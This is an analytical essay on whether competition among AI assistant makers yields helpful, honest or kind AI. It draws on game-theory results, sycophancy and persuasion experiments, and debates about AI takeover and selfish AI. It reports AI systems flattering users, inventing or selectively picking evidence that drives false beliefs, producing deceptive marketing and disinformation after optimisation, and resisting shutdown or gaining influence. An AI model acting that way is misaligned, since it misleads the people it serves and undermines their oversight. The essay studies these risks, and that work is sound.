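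Suppose each assistant always recommends its maker's drug and the doctor relies on A's. She cures 45% of her patients. The maker of B gets no bonuses and receives an average value of 0.45. If B's assistant started recommending the right drug every time, she would switch to that assistant and cure 50%. The maker of B would then receive 0.6, with 0.5 from the cures and 0.1 from the half of prescriptions that go to its own drug.

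It would do even better by being only slightly more honest than its rival, but the maker of A could then win the doctor back by being slightly more honest still. As with the two proposers who outbid each other a cent at a time, this ends only when both assistants always recommend the right drug.

The general proof uses the same idea. If the user is doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant, any provider could win her by offering that assistant's rule. Because a weighted average of the providers' values closely matches hers, a change that makes her better off by more than 2ε must also benefit at least one provider. That provider would make the change, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. The threshold is 2ε because the average may be off by ε both before and after the change.

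Collina and colleagues prove the theorem for a user who evaluates all the assistants and then deals only with the one worth most to her. In every equilibrium, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. They compare her to someone whose employer contracts with a single company after an evaluation period. Of their results, this one is closest to partner choice, and it needs no extra assumption about how much the user and the assistants know.

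In two other theorems, the user can consult every assistant before each decision. In the first, she again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, provided that such an assistant could lead her to the best action given everything she and the assistants know. The second covers a less calculating user, who reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best. She still does nearly as well as possible, apart from losses due to her own mistakes and to the limits of the conversation. This result also requires that her information and the assistants' overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. It may not hold if each is useful only in combination with the other, as with two halves of a code.

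Consulting several biased sources does not guarantee the whole truth if the sources ignore one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor who thinks he is the judge's only source tells her nothing, since she would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who thinks the same calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3 points, compared with 2 if she had full information. Although the lawyers' biases cancel exactly, she gets the whole truth only if each lawyer takes the other into account.

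### Do real preferences meet the condition?

Providers' biases might offset one another for two reasons. Their commercial interests may conflict, as with the drug makers. Or they may all try to build an aligned assistant but err in different directions, in which case the errors shrink when averaged over enough providers.

It can take many providers for the average of their values to come close to the user's. Suppose there are ten possible actions and ten possible states of the facts, and we want a 95% chance that the simple average is within 0.1 of the user's values for every combination of action and state. Under the formula that Collina and colleagues prove, this guarantee requires 415 providers with independent errors. The formula is cautious, and fewer providers might be enough if the average can be weighted, but no market has close to 415 independently developed leading assistants.

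Collina and colleagues tested the condition on data. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, play a person with ordinary moral intuitions and score 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. They then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single copy. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was the average rating given by real people, and the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. The simple average did worse on MovieLens than the best individual model, so the biases didn't cancel by themselves.

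The copies came from one model with slightly different instructions, and in the ETHICS test the same model also played the human. Collina and colleagues repeated both tests with more distinct characters, including a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ethics and fans of different genres for films, and the results were consistent. These characters still shared an underlying model. The researchers also chose them to be different, while companies that compete for the same users may have less varied aims.

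A third test used OpinionQA, which records how people and nine language models answered American opinion surveys. For each of four survey panels, Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people and tried to reproduce each person's answers by combining the models' answers. The best combination with non-negative weights consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

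All three tests measure average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error. The average can be small even when the models share a serious bias on a few questions. The proof does not require the full condition, because it involves only outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with a perfectly aligned assistant. But it is not clear that the average over a survey is a good guide to those outcomes either.

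Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, using small tables of what each outcome was worth to the user and to five or six providers. Each provider began with the rule that suited it best, and the user picked the one that was best for her. The other providers then took turns looking for a rule that would win her and leave them better off, until none could find one. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. Even there, she always got at least the minimum guaranteed by the theorem, and in some cases she got no more. Adding a second provider made a significant difference in most cases. These simulations confirm that the theorem holds in small examples, but the simulated user knew exactly what every offer was worth to her.

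### Users who want different things

The original model has a single user, or many who want the same thing. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users with different preferences. It compares two kinds of market. In the first, each provider can offer each user a different conversation rule, as an assistant with accounts and memory can. In the second, each provider offers all users the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download.

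If providers can personalise, they compete separately for each user. The follow-up assumes that each provider's preferences are roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that a weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user comes close to her own preferences. Under these assumptions, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the providers know.

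Competition can completely fail to reward helpfulness if each provider applies the same rule for sharing information to every user. In one example, two users can each gain 1 by naming the true state out of 100 equally likely ones, or take a safe option worth 0.05. Both providers know the state. The first provider gains 1/3 if user 1 names it correctly and 2/3 if user 2 takes the safe option. The second provider's gains are the same with the users swapped. Because any information reaches both users, a provider gets 1/3 by revealing the state and 2/3 by saying nothing. Both therefore stay silent, and each user takes the 0.05.

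New users can also leave existing users worse off in a market without personalisation. In another example, a provider gives its only user full information but stops when a second user arrives whom it would rather keep ignorant, and the first user's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins. Collina and colleagues also tested the follow-up's conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The condition for personalised markets held fairly well, though some groups were harder to match than others. Errors were roughly 40% larger for the stricter condition for markets without personalisation.

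The follow-up compares its result to Thisse and Vives's (1988) finding that firms able to set a separate price for each customer may be forced to cut prices to marginal cost. Low prices help customers who know what they are buying. But Klein and Leffler's firms stay honest only if they earn a profit they could lose, so the same price competition could make hidden cheating more attractive. Personalisation may also make cheating harder to detect, because one user's experience is a poorer warning to others if the assistant behaves differently with each of them.

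### What if every company wants more engagement?

The condition fails if all providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose every company wants users to spend more time with its assistant. Another hour with an assistant is worth 0.7 to a user on good days and 0.4 on bad days, while stopping is always worth 0.5. Good and bad days are equally common, and only the assistants can tell them apart. A user who stays every day averages 0.55, but she would average 0.6 if an assistant told her when to stop.

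Suppose each provider's payoff is the user's payoff plus 0.3 whenever she stays. If all the assistants keep quiet, she stays every day and every provider gets 0.85. A provider whose assistant told her the truth would win her as a user but get only 0.75, because she would stay half as often. Silence is therefore an equilibrium no matter how many providers there are. Because averaging the providers' payoffs can't remove a bias they all share, the smallest possible ε is 0.15. The theorem then guarantees her only 0.3, which is less than she would get by ignoring the assistants.

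This result depends on Collina and colleagues' unusual assumption that providers care about what the user finally does and not about being chosen. The honest provider is worse off only because, before it spoke up, it was benefiting from the hours the user spent with a rival's assistant. The assumption makes sense for drug makers, who profit from a prescription whichever assistant recommended it, but not for a company that earns money only from its own users.

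Suppose instead that two companies share the users equally and each earns 1 for every day that a user stays with its assistant. If both assistants keep quiet, each company earns 0.5 per user in the market. If one assistant starts telling users to stop on one bad day in ten, its company wins all the users and earns 0.95. The other company can win them back if its assistant does so on two bad days in ten, and this continues until both assistants tell the truth every day. Direct competition for users can overcome a bias that all the companies share, even though they end up earning less.

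This is a stronger argument for the market than the theorem, because it doesn't need the providers' biases to offset one another. But it depends entirely on users' ability to judge what an assistant is worth to them. For the bidding to start, users have to notice an improvement of only 0.005 in their average. If they notice only the full improvement of 0.05, a company has to become completely honest to win them. It would then have twice as many users, each staying half as often, and would earn the same 0.5 as before, so with two companies, neither gains by moving first.

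Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the user draws correct conclusions from what she learns and makes the best use of each assistant. They suggest that she can learn an assistant's conversation rule from its past responses to her and others. But if she misjudges what the assistants are worth to her, providers will compete on whatever she mistakes for helpfulness, and experience won't correct her about credence qualities, which she can't judge even after use.

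Competing for an audience that can't check what it hears may even make models worse. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experimental evidence that optimising language models for market success can produce misaligned behaviour. It covers uses such as sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts, where the model works for someone who wants to persuade the audience. An assistant is supposed to work for its user, so this evidence doesn't apply to it directly. The paper also notes that the harm from deceptive product claims and disinformation usually falls on the public, so even a user with perfect judgement may have no reason to leave an assistant that helps her in ways that harm other people.

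Even when results are visible, comparing two assistants can take a lot of experience. The doctor in the earlier example cures 50% of her patients with an honest assistant and 45% with a biased one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need to treat about 1,560 patients with each. Few doctors could treat that many alone, but a hospital might reach that number by pooling its records. The argument is therefore more convincing for an organisation that tests several assistants before signing a contract than for one person choosing an app.

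## The case that competition for users rewards appeal

Someone choosing an AI assistant has little to go on beyond how good its answers seem. Competition for users therefore rewards whatever makes an assistant seem good, and it rewards real helpfulness only to the extent that helpfulness has that effect.

In *Are you the customer, or the product?*, LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, compares three replies to a user who has made money three months in a row and is thinking of quitting his job to day-trade. One reply asks how he feels about the risk and offers a daily check-in. Another tells him he clearly has an edge and should go for it. The most useful reply says that three months is too short to tell skill from luck, and suggests looking at his results in falling markets, his returns after tax and fees, and his savings. LawZero argues that training favours flattery and endless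 conversation because a thumbs-up or a return visit is easy to record, while finding out whether advice was any good is slow and expensive. LawZero wrote the replies itself, so they illustrate its argument but don't show how often assistants behave this way.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a more limited version of the case in *Position*. They accept that training on preferences works well for coding, summarising and looking things up, where people can judge success at once. They object to it for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. In their example, a user keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything, and each time the comforting answer is that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is bad, so none will be rated badly, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation. The company rarely learns how things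 turned out, and its retention targets reward more conversation even when the user would be better off with less.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. A user could ask for a coach that challenges her, and could still overrule it. The ordinary mode would remain the default, which is their answer to the objection that people would find such an assistant preachy and abandon it. But because users would have to choose the challenging mode, it would mainly reach people who already know they need it.

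### What happens when the most appealing version wins

A small model with invented numbers shows how selection for appeal affects helpfulness. A company has ten versions of an assistant and keeps the one users find most appealing. A version's appeal is its helpfulness plus its flattery, here meaning everything that pleases users without helping them. Both follow a bell curve across versions, with a standard deviation (spread around the average) of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for flattery. Suppose at first that the two are independent, so a version's helpfulness can't be predicted from its flattery.

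The variance of appeal, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then 1² + 2² = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's appeal is about 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.44 above average. This gain divides between the two components in proportion to their variances, so one fifth of it (0.69) is helpfulness and four fifths (2.75) is flattery. Users get a more helpful assistant, but if the company had selected for helpfulness directly, helpfulness would have risen by 1.54.

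Now suppose that the more flattering versions tend to be less helpful, perhaps because a version that never contradicts users never corrects them either. Let the correlation be −0.6. The covariance of helpfulness and flattery, which measures how far they move together, is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The variance of appeal falls to 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, and its standard deviation to 1.61. To find the change in helpfulness, we need its covariance with appeal, which is its own variance plus its covariance with flattery, or 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The expected change is

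1.54 × (−0.2) / 1.61 = −0.19.

The winner is more appealing but less helpful than the average version, and testing more versions makes it less helpful still. If the company picks the best of 100, helpfulness falls by 0.31. With these standard deviations, helpfulness falls only when the correlation is below −0.5.

Both cases are forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the milder form regressional and compares it to picking basketball players by height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same rule as the first calculation. If a score equals the true goal plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, optimising the score raises the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the goal keeps improving as the score does. In the paper's experiments,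 however, the goal did not always rise with the score, so independent noise could not be the whole explanation.

*Embedded Agency* also describes an extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the link between measure and goal weakens only very slowly when errors are normally distributed, but it can reverse if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome depends heavily on how the error is related to the goal. In one of its examples, low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, so the highest scores belong to cases where the goal is close to zero.

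Something similar can happen within a single model during training. The simplest case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is a model that drafts *N* answers to a prompt and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The paper proves that this makes agreement with users' false beliefs more common if agreeing answers are over-represented among the high scorers. Suppose 40% of answers in the higher-scoring half agree with a false belief, 20% in the lower-scoring half do, and agreement is unrelated to score within each half. A random answer then agrees 30% of the time. The better of two answers comes from the top half three times out of four, so it agrees 35% of the time, and the best of ten agrees almost 40% of the time.

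Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for training that adjusts the model itself. Even if the reward model prefers corrections on average, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the corrections. But optimisation only amplifies a bias already in the reward, and it has almost no effect where the model would nearly always give the same verdict whatever the user believes. The paper also derives a penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. A company can therefore act against sycophancy, though this may make its assistant less appealing.

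### What users can check

Whether flattery and help differ in practice depends partly on what users can find out. Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they have to try. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Buyers may be unable to judge these even after using them. A driver whose car runs again after a repair, for example, still may not know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that buyers can still worry after paying that they bought something unnecessary.

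An assistant doesn't fit any one of these classes because one subscription covers very different tasks. The table sorts some of those tasks by when a user can judge the answer.

| Task | What the user can find out | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Making an email sound friendlier | She can read it before sending it | Search |
| Writing code | She can run it and see whether it works | Mostly experience |
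| Planning a week's meals | She knows by the end of the week | Experience |
| Explaining a clause in a contract | She may find out if there is a dispute | Mostly credence |
| Advising whether to leave a partner | She never sees the life she didn't choose | Credence |

Even code is partly a credence good, since a program that runs perfectly may contain a security hole. Users can easily judge some features of life advice immediately, such as whether it was kind and seemed to take them seriously. If they can't compare advice by its results, these features may decide which assistant they prefer.

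Legal questions show what people do when they can't easily check an answer. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority checked the advice by comparing several models, and some asked the community before acting. Others acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. People who post about their legal problems online are not a representative sample, and may well be more inclined than most to ask for a second opinion.

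The price of an answer can be a credence quality too. Many companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines the incentive to exploit customers who can't verify what they are paying for. The paper notes that smaller providers have less reputation to lose, which makes the prospect of repeat business a weaker check on them.

### Rivals and users who want to be agreed with

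Competition can also fail to correct a bias because users like the bias. Suppose half of all users believe that a certain diet works, the other half believe it doesn't, and the evidence is mixed. A user's satisfaction is 1 if an answer confirms her view, 0.6 if it is balanced and 0 if it contradicts her. She stops using an assistant if her satisfaction is below 0.5.

Suppose users are evenly split over whether a diet works. A single company that offers everyone the same assistant should make it balanced, since taking sides would drive away half its users. If a second company launches an assistant that praises the diet, all the believers will switch. A rival could then win the sceptics by telling them they are right, so the first company has good reason to tell them so first. Both companies end up with satisfied users, and nobody hears a balanced answer any more. If an assistant can adapt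 to each user, one company can please both camps. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* found that personalisation protects users, but it assumed that they judge correctly what each assistant is worth to them.

Competition can reward agreement even if users don't enjoy it. Suppose a user wants only the truth and is 80% sure of a claim. She thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right half the time. A good assistant would agree with her with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the assistant agrees, she should raise her confidence that it is good from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it disagrees, she should lower it to about 34%. Her reasoning is correct given what she knows, but a company could still improve its reputation with her by having its assistant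 agree.

This changes if she later learns the truth. The chance that the assistant is a good one is then 64% if it was right and 17% if it was wrong, whether or not it agreed with her. Rival companies then have a reason to be accurate even when that means contradicting users, because they can win customers from an assistant that merely agreed. Competition is therefore more likely to correct bias about next week's weather than about whether a user was to blame for a quarrel with her sister.

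### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when developers train models on an audience's choices. They used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages and chose one.

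In one training method, the model learned to imitate the messages that the majority preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what audience members said they thought of each message. El and Zou then tested the trained models on new material and had GPT-4o compare the messages with the originals to look for false claims and other harmful content.

The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of their contests against their untrained versions. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. With the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama, whose share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same method, even though it also won more contests. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft,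 flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The sales results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had identical rates.

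Simulated choosers may also differ from real ones. El and Zou tested this by showing people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training with the second method and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. This supports using the simulated audience to predict first impressions of sales pitches, but the comparison didn't test the political or social media results. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often. Populism and misleading sales claims again increased, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

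The simulated audience saw only the messages, but El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. A real customer would soon notice if the watch case wasn't silicone, and might return it or leave a bad review, but training included no such feedback. The experiment is therefore closer to a market for credence goods than to one in which customers come back after trying the product.

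### A chatbot that misleads a careful reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether careful users would see through flattery by simulating a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They wanted to explain why long conversations with a chatbot sometimes leave people convinced of outlandish ideas.

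The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that a vaccine is safe, and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more confident she is in a view, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

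The user assumes that every reply is impartial. One report in favour of the false view multiplies its odds by 3/2, which raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. After twelve more reports for it than against it, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot very rarely caused such a spiral. The rate was significantly higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all were.

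*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the underlying mistake as circular. The user treats examples as new evidence for her view, even though the chatbot picked them because they fit that view.

Chandra and colleagues next prevented the chatbot from inventing anything. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which true evidence to report. When the user voices the false view, an always-sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for it if at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it, which has a chance of 1 − 0.6² = 64%. When she voices the true view, the chatbot reports evidence for the false view only if both pieces support the false view, which has a chance of 0.4² = 16%. While she is undecided, these average out to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about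 71% confident in the false view, she voices it so often that more than half of the reports support it. A few unlucky rounds at the start can take her past that point, after which true statements tend to strengthen her false belief.

Finally, Chandra and colleagues gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, so that she could estimate how sycophantic hers was as they talked. This greatly reduced the number of spirals. When the chatbot could invent evidence, the spiral rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate fell once that share reached 60%, because the user noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. When the chatbot could only select true evidence, the rate kept rising with the share of sycophantic replies. The researchers think selective truths are harder to detect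 than inventions.

*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, draws on this model and on experiments with people to argue that the market is pushing AI toward sycophancy. It overstates the model's result by calling the spiral guaranteed. Even when every reply is sycophantic and the user suspects nothing, half of the simulated conversations don't end in a spiral. The model also has only one chatbot, which the user can't leave. The argument about competition also depends on misled users staying or giving good ratings. This is plausible, since the user feels that she has learned a great deal, but the simulations don't test it.

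### When flattery stops paying

The best reply to this argument is that appeal and helpfulness often go together. If the selection model's two standard deviations are swapped, so that versions differ more in helpfulness than in flattery, helpfulness rises by 2.75 and flattery by only 0.69. This assumption may be realistic when models are improving quickly and people use them mainly for work they can check. Helpfulness and flattery may also be positively correlated, perhaps because a model that understands what people want is better at both. With the original standard deviations and a correlation of +0.6, helpfulness rises by 1.24, most of the 1.54 that selecting directly for helpfulness would achieve.

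Flattery can also become obvious and put people off. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after users complained about its flattery. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic. The researchers also sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time, although we would expect one if competition always rewarded more flattery.

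But Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the participant was inclined to do. They suggest that existing models may be close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, competition would discourage companies from adding more flattery but give them little reason to remove what is already there. Users who abandon an assistant for praising everything they write may stay with one that says only true things but leaves out unwelcome ones.

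## The case that being chosen does not make an AI care about people

An assistant could be very helpful without caring about anyone it helps. According to the third position on the comparison, competition may produce helpful behaviour but does not produce kindness, meaning concern for people for their own sake. A user who needs a spreadsheet fixed has no reason to mind the difference, but it would matter a great deal if AI systems became so powerful that they no longer gained anything by helping people.

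### Other ways to win an ally

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out this position in 2022. He was answering people who hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, will become kind in roughly the way humans are. They point out that psychopaths have not taken over humanity, because people can often tell who really cares about them and prefer to deal with those who do. Baumard and colleagues made the same argument about Ann, who attracts partners because she values their interests for their own sake.

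Soares replies that kindness has substitutes. It presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making them easier to trust, which won them allies. A long record of honesty can also win allies, and so can a mind whose reasoning others can inspect. Users and employers likewise need to know how an assistant will behave, and a company can reassure them with test results, guarantees and outside inspections even if the assistant does not care about people.

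Even if training led an AI to adopt some of its partners' goals, Soares doubts that the result would resemble human kindness. People adopt others' aims only to a degree, lose patience after a while, and are more alert to some kinds of cheating than others. These details evolved in brains with slow neurons and limited calories. If they were different in a very different mind, people might not recognise the result as kindness. Power might also corrupt an AI in circumstances that nobody had thought to guard against, rather than in the familiar ways it corrupts humans.

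An AI built differently from a human brain may also learn different things from the same rewards. Soares finds it plausible that people understand others partly with the brain machinery they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for the thought of someone else's pain to be painful. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from its own states, and could then learn to predict their distress accurately without anything like sympathy. Soares offers this only as an example of how much could depend on how a mind is built.

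Soares's last proposition is that kindness acquired in training may not survive reflection. Suppose an AI is considerate only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might extend its concern to people it can't see, or it might drop the concern. Small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts can change its behaviour a lot. Soares gives the example of a person who enjoys sneering at rivals but has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops even though the enjoyment was much stronger than the doubt.

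The argument about substitutes is the most relevant to partner choice and needs the fewest assumptions about future minds. Users choose assistants based on how the assistants behave, so competition can't favour kindness over anything else that produces the same behaviour. The argument about reflection applies only to systems that can revise their own goals.

One reader objected to Soares calling kindness unnatural, because it occurs often and reliably in nature, and said he had shown only that it is contingent. Another wanted a direct argument that the details matter as much as Soares assumed. A long list of details is worrying only if getting a few slightly wrong would spoil the result.

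Steven Byrnes agreed with much of the argument but thought that evolution was the wrong comparison. Many people who hope for kind AI are thinking of how a person learns during a lifetime. Most people are born with drives that lead them to develop social instincts as they grow up. If researchers understood those drives, Byrnes thinks, they might be able to design something suitable for an AI. He warned against copying the human drives exactly, because they may depend on having a human body and growing up at human speed in a human family. AI could still become kind this way, but through deliberate design rather than competition for users.

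### How much kindness would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks it is quite plausible that a very powerful AI would be somewhat kind to people, though he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of them at about 50%. He argued this in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a later essay by Soares. He points out that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on respecting the wishes of creatures too weak to bargain with them. If a very powerful AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on this, that might be enough to spare people. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know, and they are at least slightly kind, so he sees no basis for near-certainty that such an AI would not be.

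Much of the disagreement is about how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose ten features of human life helped make us kind, and another sort of mind has an independent 10% chance of sharing each of them. If kindness requires all ten, the chance that this mind is kind is one in ten billion. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 65%. Soares's argument is closer to the first assumption and Christiano's to the second. Christiano adds that other minds may have causes of kindness that humans lack. Language models, for example, learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and being kind to people is a very good strategy during training.

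He also thinks that natural selection would do little to remove small amounts of kindness. This depends on how long selection continues. Suppose a system that spends a millionth of its resources on kindness leaves a millionth fewer copies in each generation than its ruthless rivals. After a million generations, the ratio of kind systems to ruthless ones is still 37% of what it was at the start. After a hundred million, almost no kind systems are left. Commercial assistants have had only a few generations, so selection has not had time to remove a small amount of kindness in this way.

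Christiano takes more seriously the counterargument that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, and might have removed it if it had kept optimising them as they became cleverer. Developers do keep training models as the models become more capable. Christiano thinks this would eliminate kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage during training.

Soares answered that "respecting the preferences of weak agents" could mean many things. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. An assistant that praises every plan is a milder example. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano replied that most people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try to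 help in another way.

### What evolution and AI companies select

Partner choice among humans and competition among assistants differ in what varies, what is copied, who is chosen and who gains. Human dispositions varied through unplanned mutation and recombination of genes, while AI developers plan most of their changes. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that an evolutionary process is less like standard Darwinian evolution the more it is directed by intelligent agents. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, so their products can advance in large leaps. Users also choose among only a few leading assistants, whereas human partner choice could act on many slightly different people over thousands of generations. Even if partner choice produced real concern for others in humans, that is poor evidence that competition among assistants will produce it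 in AI.

AI companies can borrow from any rival, whereas human children inherit their genes from only two parents. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less effect when such borrowing mixes lines of descent. Borrowing should also spread pleasing behaviour more easily than kind motives, because a company can study the answers that make a competitor's assistant popular but can't tell from them whether the assistant cares about users.

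A forager who picked a hunting partner got the partner's dispositions along with the partner's skills. Someone who picks an assistant gets a model bundled with an app and a price, and the company may later replace the model without changing the product's name. A popular hunting partner also ate better and could raise more children, who inherited the partner's dispositions. When an assistant is popular, the company earns the money and the model doesn't benefit, although the company may base a successor on it.

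The argument that competition favours sincere concern is weaker for AI assistants than for humans. Sincere concern protected humans from the consequences of misjudging when it was safe to cheat. A company also suffers if its assistant is caught deceiving users, but it can prevent the deception with rules, tests and monitoring. Keeping track of favours may also be easier for an AI. Christiano mentions a proposed explanation of human kindness, which is that our ancestors weren't clever enough to track favours exactly. An AI that can do so has less need for kindness as a shortcut.

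The largest difference is that developers can edit a model directly, while evolution could only keep or discard what mutation produced. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, refers to a general description of evolutionary change called the Price equation, which applies to AI systems as well as to genes. One standard form is

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

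Here *z* is the value of the trait in each individual, *w* is the number of its successors, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between an individual and its successors. E means the average over all individuals. The first term gives the effect of selection, because the covariance measures whether individuals with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The second term gives the effect of changes in the trait between one generation and the next.

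Suppose one assistant is honest in 90% of its answers and another in 70%. Users prefer the less honest one, so it has three successors and the other has one. If the successors are exact copies, average honesty falls from 80% to 75%, and the first term is −5 percentage points. If developers also train every successor to be honest 10 points more often, the second term is +10 points and the average rises to 85%, even though users selected against honesty. Developers could also train away honesty that users had rewarded, so their decisions can matter more than users' choices.

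Direct training also puts much stronger pressure on behaviour than humans faced. Developers can reward or penalise a model for millions of separate answers, whereas evolution could act only on how many descendants a person left. Developers can also test copies of a model in the same situation repeatedly, which no forager could do with a hunting partner. This should make pretence easier to detect where testers know what to look for. In these respects the comparison with partner choice is stronger, at least as an account of behaviour. Imitating human writing may also make a model kinder, but that would not result from competition for users.

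### Does competition breed selfish systems?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish, which would be worse than indifference. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Natural selection often favours selfishness, as when lions kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner.

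Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. He imagines some companies telling their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) not to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. Even if the less restricted agents rarely broke the law, they would generally do better because they would have more options. Being useful would help an AI system spread, but so would merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining influence over people. Hendrycks also warned that rewarding models for saying what people believe to be true could teach the models to tell users what they want to hear.

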